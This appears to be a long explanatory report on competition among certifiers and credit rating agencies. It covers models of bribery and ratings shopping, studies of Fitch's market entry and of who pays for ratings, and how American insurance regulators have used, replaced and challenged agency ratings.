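In the formula, λ(1 − p) is the value to the certifier of the largest bribe that the seller of a worthless product will pay. The seller can get p for the product without a certificate, since p is the average quality of uncertified products, and 1 with a forged one, so it will pay up to 1 − p. The certifier's honest profit per period is (1 − 2p)(p − c), the share of sellers who buy a certificate multiplied by the difference between the fee and the cost of the test.

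Suppose that λ is 1, testing costs nothing and the fee is 0.25, the most profitable fee for a monopolist. The largest bribe is 0.75 and the honest profit is 0.125 per period, so the certifier stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least six periods' profit today. That requires a δ of at least 0.75/0.875, or about 0.857. If a rival takes half of all future customers at the same fee, the honest profit falls to 0.0625 but the largest bribe stays at 0.75, so the threshold rises to 0.75/0.8125, or about 0.92. The monopolist therefore stays honest at interest rates of up to about 17% per period, and the certifier with half the market only up to about 8%.

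Strausz proves that the lowest fee that can keep a certifier honest does so only if one certifier serves the whole market. Certifiers that compete on price undercut one another until they reach that fee, and they stop there because buyers would distrust anyone cheaper. Price competition therefore leaves one honest certifier with all the business, rather than making certifiers dishonest. If fees stay higher, several certifiers can share a market and remain honest if they are patient enough.

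The number of honest certifiers a market can support depends on how often they get customers and how reliably buyers detect false certificates. If δ is 0.99, as it might be when a new customer arrives every few weeks, the example above has room for 16 honest certifiers. But Strausz assumes that buyers detect every false certificate. If they detect only one in ten, the same market has room for only one honest certifier. Dividing a market among several certifiers is therefore a greater worry where failures are rare or take years to appear.

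Buyers sometimes abandon a dishonest evaluator completely. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after certifying the false accounts of the energy company Enron, but Bolton and colleagues noted in 2010 that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis.

An honest certifier may even have to charge more than the most profitable fee, which is 0.25. A small increase above that fee barely reduces profit, but it does reduce the largest bribe. Some better products now go uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified products, so a seller of a worthless product gains less from a forged certificate. If the fee rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, the certifier's profit falls by 3% but the largest bribe falls by 6%. The benefit is modest, since the threshold for δ falls only from 0.857 to 0.854.

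Imprecise grades can also help keep certifiers honest, because they attract smaller bribes. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, found that a certifier that cares only moderately about the future may be able to stay honest with imprecise grades but not with exact ones. If competition reduces future profits, buyers may therefore end up with honest but less informative certificates.

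Strausz applied his argument to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred American accounting firms from selling consulting to companies they audit. Lawmakers wanted to keep consulting fees from serving as indirect bribes. Strausz argued that the ban also reduced an honest auditor's expected earnings, and therefore what the auditor stood to lose by cheating. In the formula, the ban lowers both λ and the honest profit, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

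### Duplicate checks and confusing labels

Satisfying rival evaluators also costs more than satisfying one. If a factory's five customers each require a different safety certificate, the factory pays for five audits, and its staff answer many of the same questions five times. Sellers may even seek duplicate certificates voluntarily. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) presents a model in which buyers take an additional certificate as a sign of quality. If the additional certificate is cheap enough, every seller that wants any certificate applies to both certifiers. Similarly, according to Bolton and colleagues, Standard & Poor's and Moody's both rate virtually every rated corporate bond. A second check is useful if its errors are independent and buyers see the result, but much of the money pays for repeated work.

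A different problem arises when buyers cannot tell the labels apart, because sellers can then gain by switching to the laxer one. Suppose a strict label covers products worth 0.8 on average and costs a seller 0.3, while a lax label covers products worth 0.4 and costs 0.1. If buyers know the difference, a seller that qualifies for both keeps 0.5 with the strict label and 0.3 with the lax one. If buyers can see only that a product is certified, and the labels are equally common, they pay 0.6 for either. The seller now keeps 0.3 with the strict label and 0.5 with the lax one, so it switches. As others follow, the price of certified products falls towards 0.4, at which a seller using the strict label keeps only 0.1.

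When users can't tell strict labels from lenient ones, competition between certifiers produces a race to the bottom even without bribery, as in Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Lerner and Tirole's reassuring result doesn't apply here because it assumes that users know exactly how lenient each certifier is.

A common minimum standard can help without reducing the number of certifiers. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose which test to take, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A planner could make the results more informative and lower testing costs by raising the standard required for a certificate. The laboratories that certify electrical equipment for American workplaces already compete under common standards.

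### Why a certifier cannot afford to look too lenient

Competition for clients pushes certifiers towards accuracy as well as leniency. In Bouvard and Levy's model, certifiers charge a fixed fee in advance, so they earn more by attracting more applicants. Owners of good products want an accurate certifier, because buyers pay more for products it certifies. Owners of bad products want a certifier that might approve them, but they also want its certificates to be valuable, which requires that good products carry them too.

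The most profitable reputation is therefore somewhere in the middle. Suppose a good product is worth 1 to buyers, certification costs 0.2, and the owners of good products value them at anything between 0 and 1. A certifier then attracts the most applicants if it catches about 71% of bad products. It gets 56% more applications than one that catches only half, but would lose applicants if it became more accurate, because too many owners of bad products would stay away. Certifiers therefore try harder when their reputation is poor and have a reason to slacken when it is excellent.

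The effect of competition between two certifiers depends on whether a seller can use both. If each seller can use only one, the certifier with the better reputation for accuracy takes the whole market, because good sellers choose it and bad sellers follow them. This makes each certifier less willing to relax its standards. If sellers can use both, two checks deter more bad sellers than one, so each certifier has a stronger reason to be lenient than a monopolist would.

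This is an argument for allowing only one application per product, as the EU's AI Act does for notified bodies. However, the discipline works only if buyers notice who issued a certificate and know how accurate that certifier is. A certifier that fears losing the market also has less future profit to motivate it, so Bouvard and Levy leave open the overall effect of competition. They also leave out secret ratings shopping, and including it would strengthen the case against several certifiers.

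### Changing who pays and what sellers must publish

If users paid for ratings, raters would have less reason to please sellers, and sellers could no longer hide a bad verdict. But subscribers can share a rating with people who have not paid, which makes it hard to cover the cost of a good one. Some users may also prefer generous ratings. Bolton and colleagues mention rules that allow fund managers to buy only highly rated investments. Under such a rule, a manager who wants the higher return on a risky bond has little reason to pay for a stricter rater. Another objection is Stahl and Strausz's finding that buyer-paid certifiers have a reason to limit transparency.

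Another option is to have issuers keep paying, but make the fee independent of the rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers had to pay them before the initial analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but does not prevent ratings shopping, because an issuer that has paid for a bad rating can still choose not to disclose it.

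They therefore proposed combining advance payment with automatic disclosure of every rating that an issuer has paid for. In the model, this gives the best outcome that the raters' accuracy allows. It also makes having several raters an advantage, because buyers who see all three ratings of a bond can average them. Averaging reduces the typical error to 0.58 times that of a single rating, compared with 0.75 times if buyers see only the highest rating and correct perfectly for its upward bias.

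Certifiers are unlikely to adopt such openness on their own. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) point out in *Fear of Rejection?* that sellers want to avoid the stigma of a published rejection, and that secrecy can increase a certifier's market power.

A disclosure rule has weaknesses too. A rater that has already been paid may put less work into its analysis, so Bolton and colleagues would add official oversight of rating methods. An issuer can also ask several agencies informally what rating to expect and pay only the most generous. The others would then have no formal rating to disclose, and a regulator might have to audit the agencies' dealings with issuers to find out what the issuers had been told.

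## Credit ratings after a third agency entered the market

For decades, both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated almost every American company that sold bonds. From the late 1990s, a third agency, Fitch, took a growing share of the work. The best-known study of its rise found that as Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative. Other researchers dispute that Fitch was the cause, and when S&P entered the market for rating insurance companies, it set stricter standards than the agency already there.

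### How issuers came to pay

John Moody and his early rivals sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging issuers. The economist Lawrence White, cited in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), observed that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made ratings easier to share. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed in most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could earn it about $212,500.

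Regulators began to rely on ratings at about the same time. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities markets regulator, wrote them into its rule on how much capital securities firms must hold. Only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies counted, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2024) the SEC never defined the term or explained how an agency could qualify. The SEC recognised S&P, Moody's and Fitch at first and four more agencies by 2000. Fitch merged with a rival, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two others, Duff & Phelps and Thomson BankWatch, in 2000.

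Other rules tied capital requirements for banks and insurers to ratings, or barred some investors from buying bonds rated below investment grade. Investment grade runs from AAA down to BBB−, and bonds rated below that are called speculative grade, or junk.

Fitch had official recognition from 1975 but stayed small, so recognition cannot explain why Moody's and S&P dominated. The two larger agencies rated essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, and published a rating even if the issuer refused to pay. Many investors' contracts and bond indices also required ratings from specific agencies. Because Moody's and S&P both rated nearly every bond, neither could win many clients from the other, so there was little competition between them.

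### Comparing industries as Fitch grew

In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In July 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers also began counting Fitch's ratings in its bond indices. Lehman had classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, and now used the middle of the three. A bond that S&P rated as junk could therefore count as investment grade if Moody's and Fitch both rated it investment grade.

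Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to estimate how competition affected S&P's and Moody's ratings.

Becker and Milbourn removed the effects of whatever affected all industries in a given year, and any lasting differences between industries. A simple comparison of ratings before and after Fitch's rise would also have picked up everything else that changed in those years, including a recession. Suppose that ratings rose by an average of 0.5 steps in real estate and 0.2 in transport, where one step is the difference between A− and A. They would link only the extra 0.3 steps to Fitch's faster growth in real estate.

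They found that ratings rose where Fitch grew. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the average company's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step. After they accounted for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the effect fell to one company in nine. That estimate was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. The effect was smaller for individual bonds, at about one in 17, and larger for companies with heavy debts, which gain the most from a good rating.

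Ratings became less informative about what bonds were worth, as well as inflated. Investors could in principle correct for inflation alone if every rating rose by the same amount. Investors normally demand less interest from a highly rated borrower, and this link was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. Ratings explained 14% of the differences in interest rates that other factors had left unexplained in the half of the sample with less competition, and 8% in the half with more.

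Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. The table shows how many times as likely lower-rated companies were to default within three years as higher-rated ones.

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Speculative grade compared with investment grade | B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Median | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| High (31%) | 2.2 | 1.5 |

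The fall from 7.7 to 2.2, the study's most striking result, comes from a version that does not adjust for year or industry. The published coefficients imply that the default rate of speculative-grade companies fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%, while that of investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Inflated ratings would explain the rise but not the fall, because if agencies promote the strongest speculative-grade companies to investment grade, those left are weaker on average and should default more often. Part of the change probably reflects calmer economic conditions in the years when Fitch was larger.

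The link between ratings and defaults still weakened by almost two-thirds after adjustments for year, industry and company accounts. But the evidence is thin, because the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults. When Becker and Milbourn also allowed for ratings predicting defaults better in some years and industries than in others, the result was significant only at the 10% level.

### Whether Fitch was the cause

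Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had expanded in industries that were already doing well. They compared its market share with several measures of borrowing and profitability, in the same year and in the years before and after, and only one of the 25 estimates was significant at the 10% level, fewer than expected by chance. Defaults were also no harder to predict from company accounts in the industries where Fitch expanded. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, so it did not simply attract the best ones.

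As a further check, Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with an instrumental variable, a prediction based only on its 1995 share, which later events could not have influenced. They assumed that Fitch's share in every industry would move in a straight line from its 1995 level to about 35% in 2006. A share of 5% in 1995 would rise to about 19% by 2000, and a share of 30% to only 32%. The estimated effect on ratings was larger with these predicted shares, and statistically significant in three of the four versions. Becker and Milbourn took this as support for the direction of the effect but not for its exact size.

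This check can still mislead if the industries in which Fitch started small were changing in other ways. For example, if real estate companies became safer between 2000 and 2006 for reasons that did not appear in their accounts, their ratings would have risen while Fitch was catching up in that industry, even if competition had no effect.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) attributed the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings to unobserved differences between industries, and found no such link after accounting for them. The claim that Fitch's growth inflated ratings is therefore in dispute. Their objection is weaker against the findings that ratings became less informative about interest rates and defaults, because a safer industry would more easily explain higher ratings than less informative ones.

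If competition did lower quality, ratings shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and S&P both publish a rating whether or not the company pays, so the company cannot hide a bad one. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition from Fitch reduced the future income Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it.

Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, so it had more business to protect. Becker and Milbourn reply that the growth came mainly from structured products, such as mortgage-backed securities, and that a rival reduces an agency's prospects whatever the size of the market. They could not test this directly because they lacked data on prices and on revenue from each industry.

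They also caution against applying the result to other evaluators. They cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas rating agencies often rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

### A stricter newcomer in insurance

Before S&P entered the market, A.M. Best dominated the rating of American insurers' ability to pay claims. In *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that an insurer had to be financially stronger to get a given grade from S&P than to get the equivalent grade from A.M. Best. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were also stronger than average among those with the same A.M. Best grade.

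Their explanation resembles Lizzeri's argument that a more exact certifier draws the best sellers away from a vague one. If A.M. Best gave an A to every insurer with a yearly chance of failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, an insurer at the safe end would gain by paying a stricter agency to set it apart, which a newcomer with looser standards could not do.

Becker and Milbourn point out that an earlier draft of the study measured the improvement against a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. The result therefore depends partly on that model.

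The two newcomers sold different things, which may explain why their effects differed. Fitch usually offered a third opinion to companies that already had two. Many rules and indices depended only on whether a bond was investment grade, so a generous third opinion could help a company qualify. S&P's insurance rating was valuable if customers understood that it was harder to get. Entry may therefore encourage strictness when readers compare evaluators, and leniency when a rule treats their ratings as interchangeable.

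A.M. Best stayed in the insurance ratings market after S&P entered. At the end of 2023, A.M. Best had 7,357 insurance ratings outstanding and S&P had 6,967, according to an SEC staff report (2025).

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and then bundled many of those securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. They divided each CDO into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so that tranche could earn an AAA rating even if the underlying loans were weak.

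Ratings shopping was easier with bundled mortgages than with corporate bonds. An agency can rate a listed company from its public accounts, but it needs the issuer's own data to rate a bundle of mortgages. Becker and Milbourn note that an issuer could therefore avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the data.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which is consistent with ratings shopping.

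In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Issuers' shopping for the most favourable agency cannot explain this on its own, because tranches with two favourable ratings should then have been safer.

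The agencies had also been matching each other's leniency, a behaviour that Griffin and colleagues called catering. They found that when one agency's assumptions were looser, the other raised its ratings above what its own model supported. These adjustments helped to predict later downgrades.

Suppose a bank wants Moody's and S&P to rate a $1 billion CDO. Under Moody's model, $750 million of it can be AAA, but under S&P's, only $700 million can. If S&P insists on its figure, the bank loses $50 million of AAA securities and may hire another agency next time. If S&P matches Moody's figure, investors see two agencies agree on $750 million and take this as confirmation, although only one model supports it.

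Requiring two approvals gives little protection in such a case because the verdicts are not independent. Competition made them converge on the more lenient one. The requirement works only if neither agency adjusts its standard to the other's, which is hard to ensure when the client can replace either.

Becker and Milbourn's study offers no direct evidence on these securities. Fitch already rated many of them early on, so there was no comparable period of entry to examine.

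### When investors pay

Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but S&P did not do so until 1974, which makes it possible to test whether charging issuers affects ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

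The number of agencies stayed at two throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Changes in the economy probably didn't cause it either, because both agencies were rating the same bonds at the same time. This is some of the clearest evidence that the source of an evaluator's income can affect its verdicts.

An additional agency may have a different effect if investors pay it. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, originally sold its ratings to investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk, and S&P's rating changes gave investors more information.

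This is the reverse of what Becker and Milbourn found for Fitch. A company unhappy with S&P could offer its business to Fitch, but it had no such reason to turn to Egan-Jones, which investors paid. Egan-Jones could still embarrass S&P by spotting trouble first. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it picked those attracting more investor attention, S&P might have watched them more closely anyway.

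### The rules and the market since the crisis

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's informal system of recognizing agencies with a formal one, and competition was one of its stated aims. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened supervision after the financial crisis. Agencies must now publish their methods, past ratings and performance statistics, and the SEC examines each agency every year for conflicts of interest and other failings. An agency may not rate a client that requested the rating and provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year.

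The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Its examiners can therefore object if an analyst owns shares in a company she rates, but not if her rating is too generous. Issuers still choose and pay most of their raters. Congress asked the SEC to study systems in which someone other than the issuer would assign the rating agency. The SEC's report is dated December 2012 (listed in *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), but the United States has not adopted such a system.

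The number of registered agencies had grown to ten by the end of 2024, but the three largest still dominate. According to the SEC staff report, S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. Their share of the industry's revenue fell from 94.1% in 2020 to 91.1% in 2022, then rose to 91.9% in 2023.

Some parts of the market have changed much more than these totals. More than three-quarters of all ratings are for government debt, and the three largest agencies account for 98.9% of those. Excluding government debt, their combined share is about 79%. Two medium-sized agencies, KBRA and DBRS, have gained the most market share in asset-backed securities, which bundle loans such as mortgages and student debt.

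| Securities issued in the United States in 2023 | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | KBRA | DBRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial mortgages, without government backing | 38% | 50% | 69% | 63% | 20% |
| Residential mortgages | 11% | 7% | 70% | 41% | 44% |
| Bundles of company loans | 57% | 50% | 42% | 2% | 0% |

The figures show the percentage of securities, by value, that each agency rated. They add up to more than 100% because several agencies often rate the same deal.

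New agencies still face obstacles. Many investment guidelines and bond indices name the agencies whose ratings they accept, usually the largest three, so an issuer gains less from hiring another agency. The SEC has acknowledged that the cost of complying with its Dodd-Frank rules may also discourage entry. The 10% limit on revenue from one client is a particular problem for small agencies, since a single large customer can easily reach it, and KBRA needed a temporary exemption.

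Regulators also have reason to be wary of small agencies. Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt and asset-backed securities again, after a ban more than a decade earlier. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the agency had the resources to do so "with integrity". The SEC rejected the application in August, according to Egan-Jones (2026), which expects to be able to address the SEC's concerns. According to the staff report, Egan-Jones had 20 credit analysts, including supervisors, while S&P had 1,636.

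The push for competition has reduced concentration only slightly overall. It has had the most effect in asset-backed securities, where issuers can most easily choose among agencies. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that agencies that entered this market after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established ones.

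## American insurers' bonds: rating agencies and the regulators' own assessments

American insurers' bonds allow a more direct comparison, because competing rating agencies and the regulators' own evaluators have graded the same assets. State regulators require insurers to hold more capital against riskier bonds, and for most bonds they judge the risk by the agencies' ratings. They have tried twice since the financial crisis to rely less on the agencies. In 2009 they replaced ratings of mortgage securities with estimates from a firm they appointed, and in 2024 they gave their own valuation office the power to challenge a rating.

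### How a bond's grade sets an insurer's capital

Insurers invest much of their customers' money in bonds, and they need capital of their own to pay claims if some of those bonds default. Each state regulates insurers, and the state regulators work out common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has no formal authority, but in practice it develops the capital rules (Becker and Opp, 2013, *Replacing Ratings*). Since 1994, the capital requirement for each bond has been its book value (its value in the insurer's accounts) multiplied by a percentage that depends on the bond's risk category. Regulators may intervene if the insurer's equity falls below twice the total requirement, and they must take control if it falls below 0.7 times the requirement.

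There were originally six categories. For life insurers, the charges ran from 0.4% for the safest category to 30% for the riskiest (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020, *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*). Suppose a life insurer holds a $100 million bond, and one evaluator grades it three notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than another does.

| Stricter grade | Capital required | Grade three notches higher | Capital required |
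|---|---|---|---|
| A− | $0.4m | AA− | $0.4m |
| BBB− | $1.3m | A− | $0.4m |
| BB | $4.6m | BBB | $1.3m |
| B | $10m | BB | $4.6m |

For the BB bond, the higher grade freed $3.3 million of capital. The capital that had backed $100 million of such bonds could then back about $354 million. The NAIC has since divided the categories more finely, so today's charges differ and smaller differences between ratings can also matter.

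The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office grades some bonds itself. It exempts most others from review and converts an agency's rating directly into a risk category, so an A from a lenient agency counts as much as an A from a strict one. This exemption covers roughly 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the Structured Finance Association, a trade group. Three NAIC officials, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), acknowledge in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* that an agency has only had to register with the SEC and apply to the NAIC for its ratings to count.

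The NAIC uses the lower rating when two agencies have rated a bond and the second lowest when three or more have. Its rule becomes stricter as the number of ratings rises above three, whereas Bahrain's rule for banks becomes looser as more agencies rate a loan. With five independent agencies and a 10% error rate, a bad bond passes 0.05% of the time under the NAIC's rule and 8.1% under Bahrain's. The NAIC's rule gives no protection when a bond has only one rating, as some newer and highly customised investments do.

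### One modeller for mortgage securities

Insurers entered the financial crisis with large holdings of highly rated mortgage securities, which the agencies then downgraded. S&P downgraded more than 30% of structured securities in 2008 and 50% in 2009. The existing rules tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings, and in 2009 they would have quadrupled the requirements for mortgage securities without government backing. Life insurers said their requirements had already risen fivefold in six months, to $11 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009).

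The NAIC responded by replacing the ratings of these securities with one firm's estimates of expected losses. It sought a firm to assess about 18,000 residential mortgage securities and received twenty bids. After comparing how four finalists valued individual securities, it chose PIMCO, a large bond investor. In 2010 it appointed BlackRock, another asset manager, to assess commercial mortgage securities, and in 2016 BlackRock took over the residential ones as well. The regulators paid for the estimates, so neither firm had to please issuers.

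The NAIC also introduced a new formula. Roughly,

capital = expected loss − book discount,

where the book discount is the amount by which the insurer has already written the security down. If PIMCO expects a security to lose 12% of its face value and the insurer has written it down by 10%, the insurer must hold 2%.

This formula covers the expected loss but not a larger one. A security with a 5% chance of paying nothing and a 95% chance of paying $100 has an expected loss of $5. An insurer that records it at $95 therefore needs almost no capital, although it would lose all $95 if the security failed. Accounting rules had made insurers write down most of their mortgage securities after the crash, so the formula removed most of the capital requirement. Becker and Opp found that by 2012 insurers had to hold $3.73 billion against these securities, compared with the $19.36 billion they would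 have needed under the old rules. MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association together saved $3 billion.

Becker and Opp tested the new estimates and the ratings against defaults from 2010 to 2012. Each contained information that the other lacked, but the new estimates were no more accurate than the ratings. The formula then discarded much of this information, so capital requirements were hardly any higher for the securities that later defaulted.

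PIMCO and BlackRock also traded in the market they were judging, and could have given favourable estimates to securities they planned to sell. Becker and Opp found no sign of this. But they found that both firms tended to give more favourable estimates to securities that insurers held in large amounts, even after allowing for ratings, market prices and the firms' own holdings, possibly because the regulators, who were paying, wanted to relieve the insurers. Having the regulator pay removes the issuer's influence, but can give the evaluator a reason to please the regulator.

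Insurers took more risk where capital requirements had fallen. A 2014 revision of Becker and Opp's *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* reports that the investment-grade share of the newly issued commercial mortgage securities that insurers bought fell from 92.5% in the two years before the rule change to 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, whose rules had not changed, the share fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%. But the market for new mortgage securities was small, and Becker and colleagues attribute most of the lasting effect to downgraded securities that insurers kept. Between 2009 and 2015, the junk-rated share of insurers' mortgage securities rose from 22% to 34%, while the share for their other bonds stayed at about 5%.

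Hanley and Nikolova (2021) also found in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, and that insurers with the largest capital savings were more likely to buy low-rated ones. They put the total savings at $17.6 billion, according to Ellul's summary in *Paper Spotlight*.

Becker and Opp first concluded that their results were consistent with a change "largely driven by industry interests". In their revision, they treat this as one of several possible explanations. The regulators may also have wanted to prevent insurers from failing, or from all selling at depressed prices. Either aim would justify temporary relief on old securities, but the NAIC made the relief permanent and extended it to new purchases. Large life insurers, which are presumably the most influential, gained the most. Becker and Opp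 also describe how rules can come to favour an industry without deliberate capture. Companies study new rules closely and point out mistakes that cost them money, but they have no reason to point out mistakes that save them money.

The regulators did not always side with the industry. In November 2012 an NAIC task force voted 11–2 to raise the capital requirements by changing the modelling assumptions, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *NAIC Approves New Valuation Model for RMBS, CMBS Requiring Higher Capital Requirements* (2012).

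The move from several evaluators to one probably explains little of the fall in capital, since three competing modellers would have fed their estimates into the same formula. But when the NAIC dropped the rating agencies, it gave up a check that neither it nor the insurers controlled. Under the old rules, a downgrade could raise requirements whether or not the regulators wanted it to. After 2009, the ratings of these securities kept falling while the requirements stayed flat.

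The NAIC later tried to extend modelling to collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are bundles of company loans. In 2023 it adopted a plan for its own staff to do the modelling, but postponed it several times. The American Academy of Actuaries then studied the staff's model and recommended that the NAIC keep using agency ratings but change the capital charges, with extra capital for some thin tranches rated BBB− or below. NAIC committees adopted that proposal in June and July 2026, and in August the valuation office proposed to restore the CLOs' exemption from review, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

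### Private ratings for private credit

Investors and rival agencies can compare public ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. In private credit, where investors lend to companies outside the public markets, agencies often issue private letter ratings that only the issuer and certain investors see. Insurers held $352 billion of securities with such ratings at the end of 2023, up from $190 billion in 2020, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

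Small agencies issue most private ratings, according to The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle*. In 2024 Egan-Jones rated more than 3,000 private credit investments, about 150 per analyst. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bermuda's insurance regulator has since dropped the agency from its list of recognised raters.

In 2024 NAIC analysts compared private ratings with the Securities Valuation Office's grades. Of the 109 securities that moved from an office grade to a private rating during 2023, about 97% received a better grade. The average gap was 2.74 notches, up from 2.375 in 2020. It was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 17 cases, the private rating raised the security from junk to investment grade.

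The comparison does not establish that the agencies were too lenient. It measured disagreement rather than later losses, so the office may have been too strict. The sample was also small, at about 1% of the private ratings insurers were using, and insurers had some choice over which securities moved. Suppose an agency grades 100 of 1,000 bonds three notches above the office, another 100 three notches below, and the rest the same. On average, it is no more lenient than the office. But if insurers buy its ratings only for the first 100 bonds, a study of the bonds that moved will find a gap of three notches.

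This kind of selection could mean that the agencies were not lenient, but the capital rules would be unsound even so. The insurers would be shopping for ratings, with the office as one of the raters, and would still end up with less capital.

The NAIC later withdrew the analysts' report. In a notice dated 15 May 2025, the NAIC (2025) said that the analysis needed clarifying and that the information might be misconstrued or misused, but the NAIC identified no error in the figures. According to The DESK, the withdrawal came in August 2024, months before Fitch used the figures in a report criticising smaller agencies. KBRA, one of those agencies, accused Fitch of relying on retracted data to break into private credit. Fitch replied that studies published in 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Competing agencies thus have a reason to expose one another's leniency but also to exaggerate it,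 and outsiders cannot easily check ratings that are not public.

The dispute has also reached the federal government. The US Treasury was preparing to discuss the risks of insurers' private loans with state commissioners, according to CeFPro Connect.

### The power to overrule a rating

In November 2024, the NAIC adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings. It had planned to start using the procedure in January 2026, according to KBRA, but first had to build the necessary software. In August 2026, it reported that the basic system was operational.

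A challenge begins when a regulator or a member of the valuation office's staff flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If the office's credit committee agrees, it asks the insurers that hold the bond for information, and they have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. The office then grades the bond itself. It can ask to have the agency's rating removed only if the two grades differ by at least three notches. A group of state regulators hears from the office and the insurer, which may bring the agency, and votes in private. If the group removes the rating, the insurer can still use another agency's rating, and the office's grade applies only if there isn't one.

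This gives the office a limited veto rather than sole authority. The three-notch threshold is higher than the average gap the NAIC's analysts found. In the earlier example, the office grades a bond BB+ and an agency grades it BBB. The agency's rating would reduce the required capital from $4.6 million to $1.3 million, but the office could not have that rating removed because the gap is only two notches. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances".

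The NAIC is also planning a wider review of the agencies. In May 2026 it published a draft plan by the accounting firm PwC. The NAIC would test whether bonds with equivalent ratings from different agencies perform similarly, and compare a sample of ratings with its own assessments. It could then change how it translates an agency's ratings into risk categories, or stop accepting that agency's ratings.

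S&P objected that agencies would move towards the prevailing view to avoid penalties, and then all make the same mistakes. Fitch suggested judging each agency by how often the bonds it rates default, as bank supervisors do in the European Union and Britain. These supervisors compare an agency's three-year default rates with set ranges, consider other evidence and decide how much capital each of its grades should require. This could correct for a lenient agency without requiring agencies to agree, but it works poorly for new kinds of loans with little history. KBRA argued that a short record should not by itself count against a new agency or type of asset.

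Moody's wanted a tolerance narrower than the draft's three notches, to reduce the incentive for ratings shopping. A tighter limit would serve the regulators' aim, but it could also help Moody's compete with smaller rivals.

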